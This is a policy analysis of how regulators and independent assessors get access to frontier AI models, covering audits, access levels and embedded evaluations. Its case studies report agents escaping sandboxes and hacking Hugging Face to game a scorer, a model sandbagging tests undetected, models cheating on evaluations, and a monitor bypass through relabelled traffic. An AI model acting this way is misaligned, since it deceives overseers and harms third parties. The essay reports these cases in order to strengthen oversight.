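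Supporters of negotiated access expect a willing company to be more candid than one under compulsion. Their best example is Anthropic's work with CAISI and UK AISI. Zhang (2025), in *Anthropic Enhances AI Security Through Collaboration with US and UK Institutes*, summarises the company's account. Anthropic gave the government testers extensive documentation and access to its systems in several configurations and at several stages of development. The testers found weaknesses in the filters meant to block dangerous requests, including some that let hidden instructions trick the model. Anthropic then patched the weaknesses and redesigned the safeguards.

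A developer that wants outsiders to find its mistakes may well volunteer documents that a legal demand would have missed, while one facing a possible fine has reason to answer only the question asked. But the account comes from Anthropic, which chose what to include, and it offers no comparison with compulsory testing.

Supporters also argue that the technology changes too fast for fixed rules. If a statute listed the documents a developer must submit, the list could omit the most important evidence about a model released two years later. Amodei made a milder version of this argument in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wrote that passing laws takes time, so companies should set voluntary standards "in parallel with the regulatory route". The speed of change is a good reason to avoid a rigid list, but a legislature could instead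 give the regulator a general right to whatever it needs to assess a model's safety.

The risk of theft is a stronger reason for caution. A rival or a foreign government that stole a model's weights would avoid the cost of training one, and every extra copy creates another opportunity for theft. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the government ask for the weights, which would make its testing programme an obvious target. Inspectors could avoid much of this danger by working on the developer's own computers without taking a copy. The risk of theft is therefore a better argument against handing material over than against letting inspectors see it.

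The main objection to negotiated access is that developers can disclose selectively. In October, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. If the company refuses to share it, outsiders can't tell whether it is protecting a valuable method or hiding a bad result.

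METR ran into a form of this problem when it reviewed Anthropic's report, which relied heavily on internal test suites and monitoring that the company had not published. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave them out.

A contract can at least make refusals visible. Under the agreement it announced on 15 October, Anthropic can require METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of information but cannot veto METR's findings. METR may publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what was removed, so readers would know that something relevant might be missing. But a voluntary agreement lasts only as long as both sides want it, and a reviewer who hopes for access next year has a reason not to offend the developer.

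Anthropic no longer thinks voluntary access is enough. In June, according to The Decoder, Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency able to block dangerous models. He compared this to the inspections aircraft must pass. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) included testing, auditing and embedded evaluators in an outline for legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that either state agencies or licensed third parties would carry out the tests.

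### Outside assessors under state supervision

Private assessors could do the detailed work while the state decided who was qualified and checked their standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for this. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former OpenAI policy chief who founded a nonprofit to promote independent audits, according to Fortune (2026).

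The authors note that developers cannot publish everything, because some safety information is legitimately confidential and much of it takes an expert to interpret. They think outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work, and they do not want to rely entirely on governments to have the necessary expertise, capacity and agility. They therefore want independent auditors to examine confidential material and publish conclusions that everyone can use, as financial auditors do.

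These auditors would see much more than test scores. Depending on the audit's purpose, they could interview staff and examine a model's internals, its training process, the company's use of computing power and its internal decisions. A few team members might read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator would get the full version. The regulator's experts would then check the auditor's work more often than the developer's.

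Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. They recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, as a minimum for frontier AI, and want the companies with the most advanced models to reach the second soon. At the second level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation as a whole. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues say that neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. Government inspectors would have no better techniques for detecting deception, but the law could make lying to them a crime.

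Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they may gain if audits become common. Their criticism of company self-assessment does not depend on that interest, but their confidence that private auditing can grow quickly without lowering its standards deserves more scepticism. The paper itself lists how to achieve this as an urgent problem. It also calls for an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

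*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh (Federation of American Scientists, September 2026), proposes a different way to supervise auditors. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards. Developers that opted in would pay fees to fund the system, and the clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each audit so that developers could not pick a friendly one.

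Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less suited to doing the testing themselves. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. *Slaughter* concerned the President's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission. They expect such rulings to make agencies less able to provide neutral, expert oversight. But their clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and an administration that could pressure an agency's testers might also be able to pressure the people who accredit and assign auditors. The voluntary fee is another weakness, because a developer that feared a strict auditor could stay out unless its customers or insurers demanded an audit.

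### The September 2026 pledges

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators working inside the company. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trained its models and the finished products. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was a good idea and that OpenAI would do the same.

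Anthropic was the first to act. In September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, and the two expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. By mid-October, six METR employees had office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company feared leaks of its model designs because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Other evaluators had less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needed Anthropic's approval to publish.

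In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC reported that OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. The dispute matters whichever side is right, because an embedded evaluator learns a great deal from conversations with staff, and staff who fear for their jobs will say less.

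Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that bank regulators place inside large banks. But those supervisors work for the regulator and the bank cannot send them away, whereas METR and Accenture work at Anthropic because the company invited them. The pledges therefore give outsiders unusually deep access but no right to it, and a government's own experts gain nothing directly.

### Who pays the assessor

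An auditor who depends on a developer for fees or future work may hesitate to publish a damaging report. Experts told Reuters they were concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Accenture has a further interest because it helps businesses and governments deploy AI and could lose work if they came to distrust it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

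Anthropic says its evaluators must have no stake in the company and must not depend on it financially. However, its draft bill would let a developer pay its evaluator if the payment did not affect the evaluator's independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. That condition is very hard to check, because an auditor who softens a conclusion to keep a client is unlikely to admit it and may not notice.

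The better replies would weaken the link between the auditor and the client. Under the clearinghouse proposal, a developer would not choose its auditor. Tech Policy Press published a plan for a common fund with rules on who qualifies as an independent assessor. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Together, these measures could remove most of the pressure from a single client, but the industry as a whole would still have some influence over a fund that relied on its voluntary contributions.

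Wider access would not increase the number of auditors. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of the METR team, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice, and that anyone with an employee's access also receives an employee's large volume of documents. If a law made audits compulsory while few firms were qualified, developers might wait months for one. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* argues that such delays would favour established companies. But the bill it criticises, the FRONTIER Act, would require continuing assessment only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and very large AI spending.

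### Security agencies as the main examiners

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs a House commission on AI, does not believe outside assessors can replace government. On 17 November he said they can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances for the job, according to MeriTalk. His bill with the Republican Mike Lawler would require developers to give the NSA access to their most powerful models before release, along with information about training and safety tests.

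The argument about clearances is strong for cyber weapons. To judge whether a model makes an attack on a power grid more likely, an examiner should know what foreign hackers can already do and which weaknesses the government has found in its own networks. Much of that is classified. The NSA has the information, people cleared to read it, and secure places to store a model and run dangerous tests. A private assessor would need clearances and secure rooms before it could begin. But the government already clears many private contractors, so this requirement delays private assessors but does not rule them out.

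Gottheimer's point about capacity is less convincing. The NSA employs many experts on breaking into computers, but they may know little about how developers train models or why a model behaves well only when watched. As MeriTalk describes the bill, the reviews would cover serious cyber threats and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but MeriTalk does not mention the danger that a model might act against its operators' wishes. The bill would also allow a release if the government missed its deadline, so models could reach the market unreviewed if the NSA had too few examiners.

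The public would probably learn less from the NSA than from a civilian regulator or an outside auditor. If the agency cleared a model, outsiders could not tell whether it had found the model safe or had given way to political pressure. The agency might also want to keep quiet about a weakness a model had found in foreign software, so it could use it for spying. In May, when the press reported that the White House was considering the NSA and other security offices as reviewers, Hatheway argued that a review staffed by intelligence officials and influenced by the industry would be no better than relying on a few chief executives.

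Supporters can reply that the NSA could test in secret and still publish its conclusion and a general description of its method, while sending the details to cleared staff on the intelligence committees. That would answer much of the objection. But in June the administration reportedly told CAISI, a civilian unit that had published some of its assessments, to stop publishing them, so there is little reason to expect more openness from the NSA.

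### What the disagreement depends on

Much of this dispute is about a factual question, whether testers can find nearly every serious problem by sending a model questions and reading its answers. If they can, developers have a good case for keeping their training records private. But if some important problems show up only in the records, the model's internals or conversations with staff, no government or private examiner can do the job without deeper access.

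People also disagree about whether the state can staff the work. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that government cannot keep up with the technology, while Gottheimer thinks private testers lack capacity. Both may be right, because governments, assessors and developers all recruit from the same small group of people. Moving the work from one kind of examiner to another would then do little unless somebody also trained more examiners.

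A legal right to inspect is useful only if a regulator can enforce it quickly. If lawsuits over that right dragged on as they have over congressional subpoenas, negotiated access might let regulators see more in practice, despite its gaps.

Finally, it matters whether examiners can keep secrets. Developers argue that as few people as possible should have the material because it could be stolen, while Gottheimer cites the need for secrecy as a reason to use agencies that already guard such material. To judge between these arguments, it would help to know how often examiners in AI and other industries have leaked or lost what companies showed them, and how often the companies lost it themselves.

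## What outside examiners can find at each level of access

An examiner who can only send a model questions will miss some problems, and how many depends on what else the developer provides. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a developer can grant or withhold: use of the model, information about it, and time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The paper proposes three levels of access, each including everything in the one before it, to show what "appropriate" could mean in practice.

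| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Send inputs and read outputs, including the model's written reasoning; test versions without refusal training; turn filters on or off | Retrain the model on the examiner's own data; see the probability it gives each word; see how the filters respond | Read and alter activations; use gradients; retrain the model towards any chosen goal; test the filters separately |
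| Training data | Topics left out, risky topics included, areas covered by safety training | No more than Level 1 | Detailed breakdown of the data and how the company selected it |
| Set-up | The model's standing instructions and the tools it can use | Settings and connections to other systems | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| The company's own tests | Statements about the results | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
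| Safeguards | List of safeguards, design of the filters, figures on their accuracy | No more than Level 1 | Filter thresholds, safety training data, rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |

Activations are the numbers a model's network computes while producing an answer. Gradients measure how much the answer would change if someone slightly altered the input or the network.

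The figure of 20 working days comes from the EU code, but examiners have often had much less time. In 2025, UK AISI and Apollo Research had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their reviews fell short of the lowest level of access, at least in the time allowed.

### What each level can answer

At Level 1, an examiner can find out whether a model will help with a dangerous task once its refusals are removed. The model's written reasoning often shows whether it tried and failed or held back. The examiner can also try the obvious ways to get around the filters.

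But a Level 1 examiner can't be confident that a dangerous behaviour is absent, because there are too many inputs to try. Suppose a model has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain phrase. If the phrase is three words long and the model knows 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion candidates. An examiner who tested a million a second would need about four years to try them all.

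A Level 1 examiner can't check the developer's own results. OpenAI once assured METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. Such an assurance is useful, but an examiner who has not seen the results has to take it on trust.

Level 2 makes rare behaviour easier to measure. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, an examiner who runs 1,000 tries has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of never seeing it. If the developer reveals the probability of each word, the examiner can multiply these probabilities to calculate how likely the answer is without waiting for it to appear. This works only if the examiner already has the answer's wording in mind.

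Retraining the model shows how much dangerous ability would remain if somebody worked to undo its safety training. Someone who stole the weights could do this, so retraining is a better guide to the worst case than testing with prompts alone. A Level 2 examiner also learns how the company ran its own tests, but not what happened in each run. The examiner still can't trace why the model gave an answer, or tell whether a high score came from test questions in the training data.

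At Level 3, the examiner can look for signs of deception inside the model instead of relying on what it writes. One method is to train a simple detector on the activations behind honest and dishonest answers, then apply it to new answers. The examiner can also read the company's transcripts to see whether a low score came from a weak test. But even complete access to a model reveals little about how the developer uses it, including which company systems it can reach and who responds when a monitor raises an alarm.

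More of one kind of access does not make up for a lack of another. An examiner with the full training data but only black-box access would still find most backdoors very hard to detect. An examiner with only four days can make little use of a thousand pages of internal test reports. A long review can also cause problems, because the developer may change the model in the meantime and release a version that no outsider has tested.

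Charnock and colleagues believe developers could offer Level 2 today, and some have already offered parts of it. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters and details of how the filters work. But as of January, no frontier company appeared to have disclosed more about its training data than Level 1 requires. Charnock and colleagues also reported that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private. They relied on public information, so they may have missed private arrangements.

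### Evidence that deeper access changes findings

Stephen Casper and co-authors argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that examiners shouldn't rely on a model's answers alone, because these are only a sample of the system's behaviour and examiners have to guess at the rest. A black-box examiner also can't study the system's parts separately, so a filter may hide a fault in the model behind it. A test that does find a fault gives little indication of its cause. With white-box access, an examiner can use gradients to search systematically for harmful inputs and retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. Casper and his co-authors also wanted examiners to see documents such as training records and internal test results.

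In 2025 Zora Che and co-authors, including Casper, tested part of this argument on models that anyone can download. Some of the models had been through training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. The team attacked the models with hostile prompts and by tampering with the models themselves, either training them further or changing their activations. Tampering could recover abilities that the earlier training was supposed to have removed. Its success also gave a cautious estimate of how well new kinds of hostile prompt would work. An examiner who used only prompts might therefore have passed a model that still had the dangerous knowledge.

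This is good evidence for letting examiners retrain a model, which they can do at Level 2 and above, but it is weaker evidence about the largest commercial models because the team could not access them in the same way.

Reading a model's reasoning also helps examiners detect misbehaviour. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) reports METR's finding that automated monitors caught 80% of misbehaviour on average when they could read an agent's reasoning, and 52% when they could not. However, reasoning may become a less reliable guide. OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra model, when told to, could deliberately do badly in tests without being caught by monitors designed to detect it.

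Some warning signs may be visible only in earlier versions of a model. While OpenAI was training o3, the rate at which it mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. A model that recognises tests may behave better in them than elsewhere. If later versions stop mentioning tests, an examiner who sees only the finished model may never learn that it recognises them.

Other faults are in the systems around the model. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get round the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. Those systems covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, and an agent could escape monitoring by changing one setting to relabel its traffic. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

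The METR employee also found that nobody was monitoring subagents, which an agent starts to do part of its work. Anthropic fixed this within a day. An examiner who worked only by questioning Claude could have missed both problems, even after a long time.

### GPT-6 Astra with its filters off

Even without looking inside a model, an examiner can sometimes find something that the public version would hide. On 28 September UK AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the victim gets from someone else, such as a package of code that many programs use.

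According to the technology news site The Next Web, UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The classifiers are filters that block dangerous hacking activity.

A test of the public version could not have shown how often Astra would attempt such an attack without the filters. If a filter stops a run halfway, the examiner can't tell what the model would have done next. The examiner might record few attacks and conclude that Astra keeps to its task, when the filters were stopping it. The difference also matters inside the company, because developers run models without filters for some internal tests. But UK AISI's result does not show how often a customer's copy of Astra, with its filters on, would attack anything.

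OpenAI's own tests suggested the opposite. OpenAI reported in its safety overview that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. It also reported, in Astra's system card, that Astra had received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both sets of results can be right, because a model may behave well in routine work but badly when it comes across an opportunity to attack. But an official who had read only OpenAI's summary would not have expected UK AISI's result.

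Under the January scheme, switching off the filters counts as black-box access and belongs to Level 1. A regulator with the right to do this could therefore learn a good deal without seeing a model's weights.

An outside examiner that runs its own tests would also take on some risk. In a separate exercise in July, UK AISI ran seven models 122 times in total on two simulated networks. It switched off the classifiers and left internet access on, because a human attacker would have it. The institute later published an incident report about the agents' unsanctioned behaviour.

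### How an embedded assessment works

Embedded assessments are the kind of inside review that Amodei and Altman pledged to allow. Only two had taken place when Charnock and colleagues described the method in September, so much of what follows is what they recommend rather than established practice.

The developer and the examiners first agree on the scope. The proposed starting subjects are how the company monitors its own AI agents, what limits it places on them, and whether its models pursue the goals they should. The examiners then turn each subject into questions they can test. For monitoring, they would ask how much of the agents' activity the monitors cover, how often the monitors catch harmful behaviour, and whether anyone reviews alarms in time to prevent damage.

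The agreement also sets out the examiners' access rights. They should be able to see what the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can see, usually on the developer's laptops and with limits on what they can take away. The agreement should also let them request more access as new questions come up. The developer would either grant these requests or give the examiners a specific reason for refusing.

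The examiners then gather evidence from computer systems, documents and staff, and check each source against the others. Suppose a company claims to monitor nearly all of its agents' activity. The examiners could read the figures, ask an engineer what activity they leave out, and send test traffic through the system to see whether the monitors detect it. Such a check could have been useful at OpenAI. The company reported that less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored, but the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cyber tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

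Examiners can learn things from interviews that nobody has written down, such as which alarms staff routinely ignore. Examiners can also attend meetings, watch demonstrations and read internal message channels. But employees may censor themselves in front of an outsider or move sensitive conversations elsewhere. Examiners can use interviews to decide where to look, but they still need records or tests to confirm what they hear.

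Once the examiners have a draft, the developer gets a limited time to point out factual errors and ask for sensitive details to be removed. If they still disagree about a finding, the examiners keep control of the text, and the developer can publish its response alongside the report. A named senior employee would be responsible for acting on the findings. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body. In later, stronger versions of the arrangement, a government body would hear about a serious problem if the company's own oversight failed to deal with it.

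The paper calls for a detailed public report at least every three months. As in Anthropic's October agreement with METR, the developer could remove only narrowly defined kinds of information. The examiners would state whether any removal affected their conclusions. The paper also describes a weaker option, an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings and disclose only the purpose and dates of the review. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would let it suppress the reports the public most needs to see.

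### The Hugging Face investigation

The second embedded assessment followed the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness. The agents escaped their isolated environments and hacked Hugging Face over several days. OpenAI then let in two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study what the agents had done and why. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

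OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and worked together, and whether they tried to hide their actions. They ruled out assessing OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. A regulator deciding whether the company could safely resume testing would need answers on most of these subjects.

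METR's team planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. It received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and a copy of the message board the agents had used to communicate. It spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000, to analyse the data.

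The team could not question the main model involved, an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack. The team also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but it could ask for more data and often got it.

METR concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Their main motive for the attack was apparently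 to learn how the scorer worked.

An examiner who saw only the agents' actions would probably have concluded that they were trying to steal the answers. METR reached a different conclusion because the transcripts included the agents' reasoning. The difference matters for prevention, since hiding the answers more carefully would not stop an agent that already has them.

The extra visits also changed the team's findings about how the agents coordinated their work. On the first two visits, the team worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The team had thought that "PHASEONE", a term that appeared often in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit it learned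 that the term was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the cheating.

METR disclosed the report's weaknesses. It estimated that its data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Agents had also faked parts of the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts, although all the cases METR found were small and easy to spot.

The amount of material caused a more serious problem. Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the team relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. These analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The analysis agents made mistakes and often accepted the attackers' own account of what they were doing. In one case, an analysis agent did not make clear that an attacker had acted deceptively when it used stolen credentials to submit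 malicious code under an innocent description. METR saw no sign that its analysis agents had lied, but it was not confident it would have noticed.

OpenAI also had more control over publication than the September paper recommends. It could remove any non-public information except a general description of the review's scope and terms. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in the public version. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it had noted otherwise. It also admitted that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its drafting decisions. METR stood by its findings, but readers can't tell how much this worry softened the wording.

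OpenAI published its own report on the same day. METR had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed some matters.

The investigation does not match any one of the three levels. METR had records as detailed as Level 3 would provide for the events under investigation, but it had less time than Level 1 requires and could not use the main model. It could therefore explain what the agents had done in July but not test whether they would do it again.

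### Missing comparisons

These cases show that deeper access can reveal important problems, but they don't show how much each kind of access adds. METR's employee at Anthropic had access to the live systems, three weeks to work and considerable skill. A less experienced examiner with the same access might have found nothing, and METR might have found some of the same flaws from good documents.

To separate these effects, researchers would have to plant known faults in a model and give similar teams different levels of access. In a small exercise of this kind published in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had neither, failed. The result supports deeper access, but since only one team was restricted, it could partly reflect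 who was on that team. Nobody appears to have published a larger trial that compares the three levels on a leading commercial model.

Developers' experience also shows that full access is not enough to guarantee that tests detect misalignment. Anthropic studied a version of its Opus model, nicknamed "Hacker-Opus", that learned to seek rewards by cheating. According to Charnock and colleagues' September paper, the company's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in the model, although it readily joined a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. The company had the weights, the training records and as much time as it wanted, but its standard tests did not include the situation in which the model misbehaved.

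Much of the argument for deeper access also comes from people who work together. Casper is an author of both 2026 papers and of the work from 2024 and 2025. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but the four papers' agreement is not agreement among four independent assessments.

All the successful reviews took place at companies that chose to allow them, and a developer may invite examiners only when it expects a good result. Anthropic and OpenAI both let METR publish embarrassing findings, which counts in their favour. But outsiders don't know what examiners would have found at companies that refused, or in the parts of OpenAI that METR agreed not to examine.

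## Whether regulators have people who can interpret the material

An examiner who obtains the records still has to interpret them. That can be hard even when the result is a single published number, as with two tests from 2026.

### Three runs in ten, then six

UK AISI tests models' hacking skills on two simulated company networks, or cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps to complete, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic later gave the institute a newer checkpoint, which is a version of the model saved during training. This version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A hurried official might misread these results and tell a minister that the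 model had become twice as good at hacking.

Ten runs are too few to show that. A model with a true success rate of 45% will sometimes succeed in three runs out of ten and sometimes in six. Statisticians therefore calculate the range of true success rates that could plausibly have produced a result. For 3 successes in 10, the 95% exact interval runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in only about one in forty sets of ten runs, and a model with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely. For 6 in 10, the interval is about 26% to 88%, so any true rate between 26% and 65% is consistent with both results.

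A more direct check pools the 20 runs, nine of which succeeded. If the checkpoints were equally good, the later checkpoint would get at least six of the nine successes by chance about 18% of the time, and a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 37% of the time. With 100 runs each and the same proportions, the intervals would shrink to about 21–40% and 50–70%, and the improvement would be clear.

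The later checkpoint is probably better, because it also finished the other range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before. An examiner with the full logs could say more by comparing how far each run got, which uses much more of the evidence than counting complete takeovers. The earlier checkpoint, for example, completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and the next-best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

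The examiner would also have to know the test conditions. UK AISI let each run use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and believes that a bigger budget would probably have raised the scores. A low score might therefore understate what a well-funded attacker could do. But the networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them, so a high score is weak evidence that it could break into a well-defended bank.

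Even a model's name can mislead, because it can cover more than one version. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* found that some people who thought Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were relying on tests of an earlier version. They may have been right about that version.

### Eleven hours or 270

METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that were not allowed in the task. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR got three very different time horizons, depending on how it scored the runs with cheating.

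| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts a two-day task ten times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails twice and cheats six times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the testers leave out the runs with cheating, the rate is 50%, but only four runs remain. Leaving out such runs removed all of METR's data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

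Which figure to use depends on its purpose. A business that wants to know how much work it can hand to the model should count cheating as failure, because the work didn't get done. METR usually does the same. A regulator worried about hidden ability has less reason to do so, since a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task honestly. For a regulator worried about hacking, some of the cheating is evidence of skill. For example, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. But counting such a run as a success would make sense only if breaking the test was about as hard as doing the task.

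The reader would need to know which tasks the model cheated on, how the testers caught it, and what the instructions said, since METR thinks their wording can affect how often a model cheats. Ideally, the testers would close the loopholes and run the tasks again.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It instead judged from the long-term trend and other test scores that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That was sensible, but OpenAI, Sol's developer, had supplied those scores. An official who saw only the first figure would not have known there was a problem, because 11.3 hours looks unremarkable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out that this is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

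### Challenging a safety case

A safety case combines many such results into an argument. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) was describing safety cases as one of the company's new processes.

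A Chinese account of the September post, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, explains that the documents should cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it, and monitors it. A short safety case along those lines might look like the invented one below.

| Part of the case | What the developer writes | What an examiner should ask | Expertise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Continuing this training run will not cause serious harm outside the company | What counts as serious? Does the claim cover tests run during training? | Risk analysis, law |
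| Argument | Training discourages misbehaviour, the sandbox holds a model that misbehaves anyway, and monitors catch one that gets out | Could a single fault defeat all three protections? | Safety engineering |
| Evidence on training | Staff and AI agents checked the training tasks for loopholes | Which tasks did nobody check? Does the model behave differently when it notices a test? | Experience of training large models |
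| Evidence on the sandbox | A team of attackers failed to break out | How skilled were they, and what were they not allowed to try? | Network and cloud security |
| Evidence on monitoring | Monitors caught 99 of 100 planted attempts | Did the planted attempts resemble what this model would do? | Statistics, long practice in reading transcripts |

A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep a program away from everything else.

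The argument is the easiest part to accept too quickly. Suppose the sandbox fails against 1% of serious attempts to escape and the monitors miss 1% of misbehaviour. If the two failures are unrelated, one attempt in 10,000 ends in an undetected escape. But a model skilled enough to break out may also know how to avoid the monitors. If they miss half of the attempts that get through the sandbox, the chance rises fiftyfold, to one in 200. Someone trained in safety engineering would check early whether the argument wrongly treats the failures as unrelated, while an examiner who knew only machine learning might not.

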